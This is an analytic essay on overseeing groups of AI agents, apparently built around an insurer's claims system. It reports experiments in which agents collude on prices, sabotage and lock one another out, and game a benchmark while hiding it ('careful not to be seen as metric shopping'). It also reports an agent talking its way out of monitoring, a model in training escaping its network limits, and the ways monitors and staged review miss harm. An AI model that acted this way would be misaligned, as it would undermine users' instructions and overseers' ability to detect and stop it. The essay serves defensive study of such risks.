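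With about a quarter of the cases reviewed, reviewing the closest votes left 10.0% of verdicts wrong, reviewing cases at random left 9.4%, and starting with the unanimous ones left 6.7%. But if bad evidence makes voters wrong 80% of the time instead of 90%, reviewing the closest votes works best. An insurer that doesn't know which situation it is in should first have people examine a random sample of both close and unanimous verdicts, although this means paying them to look at many claims on which every assessor agreed and was right.

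Discussion before a vote can worsen a group's decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. Over 400 runs per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

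An orchestrator could prevent much of this by having every agent submit its facts and provisional verdict on a form before it sees anyone else's. The agents would lose some of the benefit of thinking together, since one agent's fact may only seem relevant after another has spoken. Giving all the facts to one agent would work better still, but that agent would need access to everything, which least privilege is meant to avoid.

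Shared errors can also cause harm across organisations that never deal with one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even when each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is harm. But no firm could see the pattern in its own records. A firm could reserve a few interviews for randomly chosen applicants, but this would weaken its shortlist, and it would have little reason to do so on its own.

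### Two million requests for a hundred jobs

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon flooded the system with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic reports these numbers for only one run, so it may be an extreme case.

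Each agent has reason to ask more often as long as the others are competing for the same slots. Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In a different experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their code branch the same name. People competing for a shared resource would be unlikely to all invent the same tactic within a few minutes.

This is the easiest of the pattern harms to prevent, because the pattern is just the number of requests. A limit on each agent's requests would have stopped the flood. Such limits are standard in ordinary software, so a designer could add one without foreseeing this particular failure.

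The main drawback of a fixed limit for each agent is idle capacity. Suppose a system can handle 60 requests a minute from 30 agents, and each agent may send two. If only three agents have work to do, they can use six of the 60. A queue in which each agent registers a job once and waits its turn would avoid most of that waste, but the queue's code would have to be fair, and urgent jobs would need a way to move ahead.

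If the agents belong to different owners, the limit has to be enforced at the shared resource. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that restrains its own agents loses out to organisations that don't restrain theirs.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product. Each agent bought it at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers set their own prices and customers buy from the cheapest. If the sellers compete only once, the price falls to about the wholesale cost, because a seller can slightly undercut any higher price and take every customer.

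Repeated dealings change this, because a seller that undercuts the others today may face a price war tomorrow. Suppose $n$ sellers all charge a high price and share a total profit of $\Pi$ in each round. One that undercuts takes almost all of $\Pi$ for a single round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be what a euro in the next round is worth today. It is lower if the sellers are impatient or if the game may end soon. Keeping the high price is worth

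$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\left(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)}$$

Undercutting is worth $\Pi$. The high price can therefore last if

$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \geq \Pi, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With three sellers, $\delta$ must be at least 0.67, and with eight, at least 0.875. More sellers make collusion harder, since each gets a smaller share of the high profits and has more to gain by undercutting. But a seller that changes its prices every minute has little reason to value the next minute's profit less than this minute's, so $\delta$ may be very close to 1, which would make the condition easy to meet.

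High prices can last when the condition holds, but sellers won't necessarily reach them. When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings, which would also have exposed any undercutting at once.

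Anthropic describes the second result as collusion too, but price matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers with the same costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, but those prices would be low, and Anthropic doesn't give the prices in this version. Copies of one model also don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

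A ban on discussing prices would catch the first kind of collusion but miss the second. Rules on individual prices don't help much either. If repair firms' agents all quote €1,400 for a job, they may be colluding, or copper pipe may have become more expensive.

An exchange could make collusion less stable by hiding the prices. If undercutting stays secret for $k$ rounds, the seller that does it keeps the extra profit for that long, and the condition becomes

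$$\delta^k \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With eight sellers and a delay of five rounds, the threshold rises from 0.875 to about 0.97. Agents that reprice every minute may well exceed that, so a short delay wouldn't be enough. Sealed bids would hide more, because the exchange could pass each firm's bid only to the customer and tell the firm only whether it won.

Secrecy also leaves honest firms with less information, and a new firm has to guess what to charge. Customers can't compare offers before they ask for a bid. An exchange could also cap prices, but if the cap is too low, firms will turn down difficult jobs. The exchange has to impose all these controls, because a seller has little reason to stop its own agent from matching other sellers' prices.

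### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the last Anthropic experiment considered here, the researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Any large company could make the mistake of assigning work this way. The researchers did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

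All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. For example, they shut rivals out of their accounts, repeatedly stopped rivals' programs and disguised code as someone else's. Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a resolution.

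| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force, or with no settlement in the time available |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by a lockout that the agents later reversed in favour of a truce |
| Mythos 5 | A truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after a lockout |

The 98% is a big improvement, but it measures whether the agents stopped fighting, not whether they did what their users wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language made the program fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and its private reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost, conceded and dropped their users' instructions.

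At most one of the three users could have got what they asked for, but the choice belonged to the people responsible for the program, who might have cared more about which language their staff could maintain than about speed. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. That is a much better result than a truce without these steps, but both count equally toward the truce rate.

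The agents had administrator rights on the machine, so even the lockouts were within their technical permissions. Narrower rights would have prevented the worst of the sabotage but would not have resolved the conflict. Each agent needed permission to replace the program to do its job, so the three could have kept replacing one another's versions.

A lock would have prevented it. The orchestration layer lets only one agent at a time claim the program, and if a second agent is instructed to change it, the layer blocks the change and alerts a person. Databases have used locks this way for decades. However, locks cause delays. Two agents that could safely have worked on different parts of the program have to take turns, and an agent that stalls while holding the lock delays the others until the lock expires. Smaller locks, such as locks on single files, reduce the waiting but let through conflicts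 that span several files.

A lock also protects only the resources that its designer knew agents might conflict over. Suppose an insurer tells one agent to settle claims faster and another to reduce the amount it pays out. The first agent relaxes the rules on which documents customers must send, and the second tightens the rules on which claims go to a human handler. They never change the same setting, so no lock stops them, yet each may keep undoing the effect of the other's changes. To catch this, the orchestration layer would have to compare the agents' goals, which a fixed rule can't do unless somebody has written down how the two settings interact.

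## Whether orchestrators, monitors and people can recognise trouble in time

When no fixed rule describes a harm, a model or a person has to detect it early enough to stop it. In the claims system, a model orchestrator might detect the harm because it receives every result. If it doesn't, the trusted monitor or the human claims handler might. Any of them can misread a case, and they can each process only a limited amount of information.

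### Orchestrators that lose track of the job

An orchestrator's central position helps it notice trouble but also lets it cause some. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four systems in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned work to agents that searched, browsed the web or wrote code. Human annotators blamed each failure on either the orchestrator, for bad planning, or a worker agent, for misusing a tool. On average, they blamed the orchestrator for 67.7% of failures. Orchestrators often lost track of what the workers had already done, so they repeated steps or ended the job too soon.

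The 67.7% partly reflects how failures are attributed in such a system. Zhu and colleagues point out that an orchestrator plans around many of its workers' errors. If the new plan fails, the failure counts against the orchestrator, even though a worker made the original error.

In a second test, more than 20 models took turns directing the same seven workers on 679 tasks. The table shows four of them.

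| Orchestrator | Detecting and recovering from workers' errors (score out of 100) | Steps it got right | Tasks it completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 61% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 25% | 12% |

All four handled workers' errors well, yet none completed half of its tasks. Gemini completed 44%, and no other model did better. This is probably because a failed search shows up in a single report, whereas a job can drift off course while every report looks fine. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which got 25% of steps right when set to reason at length and 30% when set to reason briefly. The brief setting also used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think that a long chain of reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports.

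These completion rates are out of date. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and a year later one lead agent directed 999 helpers through the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. GPT-5 also did surprisingly much worse than the older GPT-4.1, so the test may partly have measured how well a model suited this set-up.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to see an orchestrator getting confused. If it would call worker $i$ next with probability $p_i$, its uncertainty is the entropy

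$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to call, $H$, is 0 when it is sure and about 2.8 when all seven seem equally suitable. The proposed formula predicts that $H$ swings up and down early in a job and then climbs slowly as reports pile up. But the formula has six adjustable numbers, and the main tests fitted it to only six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence that it describes what really happens. An orchestration layer could log $H$ and call a person when it climbs too high, but this would miss cases where the orchestrator is certain and wrong.

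### A coordinator that the other agents couldn't see

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) argues that good results can hide trouble inside a group of agents. If so, an insurer that judged its orchestrator only by results could miss that trouble. Fukui, a psychiatrist, ran 365 simulations, each with five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a known leader. In others, the same agent coordinated secretly, and the other four received its edits as automatic policy updates. The remaining groups had no leader. About half the groups also received long ethical instructions.

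In 180 of the runs, the agents shared a home managed by an automated system that made increasingly abusive demands and finally told them to choose someone to expel into the cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which usually contained a contradiction, a security hole and a plan for intrusive tracking of employees.

For the first task, Fukui calculated a "dissociation index". It rises with the proportion of private notes among an agent's actions and the number of protective words the group uses, and falls with the number of sexual words. Among groups given the ethical instructions, those with a hidden coordinator scored about one standard deviation higher than those with a known leader. Private notes made up 44% of hidden coordinators' actions, 22% of known leaders' and 11% of those of workers under a hidden coordinator. Yet in the software review, every group was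 credited with finding at least one planted fault, whoever was in charge.

There are good reasons to doubt that this shows a danger. Fukui told the hidden coordinator that the others didn't know it existed and couldn't directly see what it said, so it had little reason to address them. He found the gap between coordinators and workers only after the fact, and he acknowledges that nobody has validated his keyword counts against human judgement. The index and the review also come from different tasks. The review's perfect score is hard to interpret too, because all 60 groups that reviewed a clean specification used some of the same keywords.

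Fukui recommends telling workers that an orchestrator exists and watching the ratio of private to public messages. Telling workers is easy, but watching the ratio would probably flag any orchestrator whose job is mostly to think and plan. The study supports logging an orchestrator's private reasoning so that a monitor can read it, but it doesn't show that hidden orchestrators do more harm.

### What is left of the instrument view

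When a model runs the claims system, the insurer writes the model's prompt, but the model does more than follow it, because it also decides what to tell each worker and which of the workers' warnings to take seriously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case in which an agent overruled its subagent's objection to weakening oversight.

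The instrument view still holds for what fixed code controls, such as the payment ceiling, but not for the orchestrator's judgement. Suppose an assessor writes that an invoice "may be forged, but the amount is normal", and the orchestrator passes on only that the amount is normal. The payment then goes out without any agent exceeding its permissions.

The insurer can move some of these decisions back into code, for example by automatically copying every doubt a worker reports into the case file, word for word. For each remaining decision, it can ask whether it could tolerate the orchestrator's worst choice. A bad choice of assessor for a small claim is probably tolerable, but a decision to skip the monitor isn't. The more decisions the insurer moves into code, the less it gains from using a model as orchestrator. A second model could supervise the first, but it would need oversight too, so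 the chain of supervision has to end in fixed code or a person.

### What monitors miss

Bisconti and colleagues argue that a monitor trained like the agents it watches may share their blind spots. Anderson writes that monitors usually already run on a different model from the agents, but rarely on one from a different family. He also considers it an open question whether ideas that spread from agent to agent could reach their monitors.

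The value of a second monitor depends on how far its errors overlap with the first one's. If each monitor misses a share $m$ of harmful cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss the same 5.5% of harmful cases, so the second monitor catches only half as many of the first one's misses as it would if their errors were independent. Anderson doesn't measure this correlation for monitors, but the shared errors among voting models described earlier suggest that it is well above zero, even across model families.

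Using a monitor from another model family can mean sharing confidential information. An insurer would have to send its customers' files to a second supplier, and an AI developer might have to show a competitor how its unreleased models behave. Some of the most useful monitors can't come from outside because they need access to the model's internals. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI screens its agents with activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. These probes may pick up something that the model never writes down.

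Monitors that read text depend on what the agents choose to write. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI tests models for monitorability during training and before deployment. Anderson expects training agents in groups to make monitoring harder, since agents with limited room for messages have a reason to write in ways that people can't easily follow.

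He also warns that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring follows agents individually and can therefore miss harm spread across several. OpenAI has similarly concluded that, for single agents that work for hours or days, checking individual actions is no longer enough to track intent across the whole run.

The remedy is a monitor that covers the whole system. The insurer's monitor could read all agent activity on one insurance policy, or all activity involving one bank account. It can't compare every agent with every other, because 1,000 agents make almost 500,000 pairs, so someone has to choose how to group the activity. In sensitive cases, OpenAI has an automated investigator compare an agent's transcript with network logs and other records, which helps when the transcript leaves something out. A monitor like this needs access to nearly everything, which conflicts with least privilege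 and makes the monitor worth attacking.

### How much people can read

People are the last check, and they are slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face posted over 70,000 messages in five days, or about ten a minute. At 30 seconds per message, keeping up would have required five people reading around the clock, or about 20 full-time staff. The full transcripts were longer than the messages. The investigators' agents analysed about 1,300 of them, and even if each contained only a million tokens, one person would need more than 35 working years to read them all.

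A company would normally have people read only what its monitors flag, but they can still fall behind. Suppose a claims handler needs six minutes on average for a flagged claim and so can clear $\mu = 10$ an hour, while $\lambda$ claims arrive each hour. If both the arrivals and the review times vary randomly in the standard way, the average time from flag to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

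| Flagged claims per hour | Share of the handler's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 11 | More than all of it | Keeps growing |

A handler who is busy 95% of the time takes ten times as long to reach a decision as one who is busy half the time, so an insurer that wants fast decisions has to pay handlers to be idle for much of the day.

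Shared errors make this worse because flags arrive in bursts. If a faulty update produces 300 flagged claims in an hour, the handler has 30 hours of work. Software that groups similar flags would help, since the handler could examine ten of the claims, recognise the common cause and hold the rest. Without it, a handler under pressure may approve claims without reading them, much as the users of Anthropic's coding agent paid less attention as requests multiplied.

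### Oversight without reading everything

Supporters of oversight at the orchestration layer can reply that nobody proposed that people read everything. OpenAI's monitors weren't running during the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't show that human reviewers were overwhelmed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

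The company now reviews agents in stages. Probes first screen most activity. Whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, goes to a reviewer model that looks for deception or unauthorised actions. If it finds any, an agent investigates in more detail, and only the cases that still raise concern are passed to people. NDTV Profit reports that training runs of the most capable models and OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

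Staged review can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and the probes flag 2% of them. With the random sample added, the reviewer model checks 69,000 actions. If it escalates 1% of these to the investigating agent, which escalates 5% of those to people, they get about 35 cases a day. At six minutes each, these take three and a half hours to review.

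The saving means that people see fewer of the harmful actions, because an action reaches them only if every stage passes it on. If each of the three stages recognises 90% of harmful actions, people see about 73% of them. Defence in depth, which OpenAI also relies on, has the opposite effect, because any one layer can stop a harm that the others let through. Three independent layers that each stopped 90% of harms would together stop 99.9%.

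The random sample partly makes up for what the probes miss. If they fail to flag a problem that occurs $k$ times, the chance that at least one instance is in the sample is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If reviewers check a random 5% of actions, their chance of seeing a problem at least once is 5% if it occurs once, about 51% if it occurs 14 times, and 90% if it occurs 45 times. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated problems, such as low offers to older customers, provided the reviewer can recognise them, but it will usually miss a single disastrous action.

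Other controls need even less human attention. A limit on payments or requests works even if nobody notices a problem. Staged approval lets one careful review cover thousands of later actions. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. An insurer could introduce a new assessor in stages, first testing it on old claims, then having a person approve every verdict, and only later checking just a sample. But a review covers the system as it was at the time, and a new model or a new kind of claim can make that review out of date.

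### Noticing, deciding and stopping

For oversight to be timely, someone has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and carry out the decision before the harm is complete:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages risk describes a central system, Control Room, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job receives an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the number is still valid, and provides no output if someone has cancelled it. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, which spare Control Room from answering every request afresh.

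This works on the same principle as the payment tool in the claims system. Nobody has to ask the agents to stop, so it doesn't matter whether they are corrigible. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if the system goes down. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the switch, but an ordinary fault can stop every job. That may be acceptable in research, but in a hospital or a power grid a sudden stop could cause harm.

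The kill switch may account for only a small part of the time it takes to stop a run. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it after another three. The run continued until about two and a half hours after the alert because of confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically. The switch's 35 seconds is less than half a percent of that time, and Control Room would have helped only if a person or an automatic rule had triggered it.

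OpenAI has since automated some of that decision. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The rule suits this case because a model in training is never supposed to reach the internet. When signs are harder to interpret, a company could stop the job by default unless a person shows within a set time that the alarm was false. It would then lose good work to false alarms, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its alarms lead to unnecessary stops.

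Stopping a model's output doesn't stop everything the model has started. CIOL notes that the rest of a research job may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model's output. In Anthropic's experiment with job queues, the flood of requests came from programs the agents had written, which could have kept running without the agents. An insurer that stops its agents should therefore also suspend their permissions and hold any queued payments.

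How much time people have to respond depends on the harm. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the new monitors raised the alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, enough time for even a slow decision.

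Other harms leave almost no time to catch them. OpenAI's reviewer model checks sensitive work at the end of each turn, or when an agent summarises earlier work to make room for more, and the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A bank transfer takes seconds, so it could go through before the next check. For harms this fast, either the check has to come before the action or the action's effect has to be delayed, for example by holding payments until the evening.

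### When no single step is at fault

Before a stopped system restarts, someone has to work out what to change. OpenAI kept the training and evaluation of its most capable models paused for 11 days after the September incident. Investigators could point to one gap in the network restrictions, but when a group of agents fails, the cause is often harder to trace.

Suppose three agents estimate, one after another, how much money the insurer should set aside for a repair, and each may add 10% for uncertainty. The estimate for a repair that will cost €10,000 rises to €11,000, then €12,100, then €13,310. The insurer can tolerate an estimate 15% too high, but this one is 33% too high. Removing any single margin would still leave an estimate of €12,100, which is 21% too high. The usual way to assign blame, which is to look for the step that would have prevented the failure if corrected, therefore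 doesn't work here. Every agent followed its instructions, and the fault lies in the rule that let each one add a margin to an estimate that might already include one.

The same test can also identify too many steps as causes. When the intake agent misreads €180 as €1,800, the insurer would have avoided the overpayment if the intake agent had read the figure correctly, if the assessor had looked at the invoice, or if the monitor had noticed the mismatch. Having several causes is no problem when the insurer only wants to prevent a repeat, since it can choose the cheapest fix. It is less helpful if the agents come from different suppliers and the insurer wants one supplier to pay.

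Investigators can look for joint causes by rerunning a case with different combinations of steps corrected. Three steps give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. Each combination needs repeating, and at 50 runs each, ten steps would take more than 50,000 runs, so in practice investigators have to guess which few combinations matter.

Testing each agent alone wouldn't have revealed the multiplying margins, because each agent would have passed. Anderson accepts that tests of single agents might elicit some of the bad behaviour seen in groups, but they can't show how a group will develop or what its members can do together. Agents' abilities can also change when they work in a group. In Fukui's small pilot studies with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, groups found at least one planted fault in 89% of runs in the first round and 11% in the third. He thinks the social side of the exercise distracted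 the agents from the text, but 26 runs are too few to establish the cause.

The overseers also need testing in the live system. An insurer could add 20 invented fraudulent claims to the system each month, with payments blocked, and record which overseer caught each one and how long it took. If the monitor and the handler together caught 18 of the 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%, so the insurer would need several months of results to tell whether its overseers were improving.
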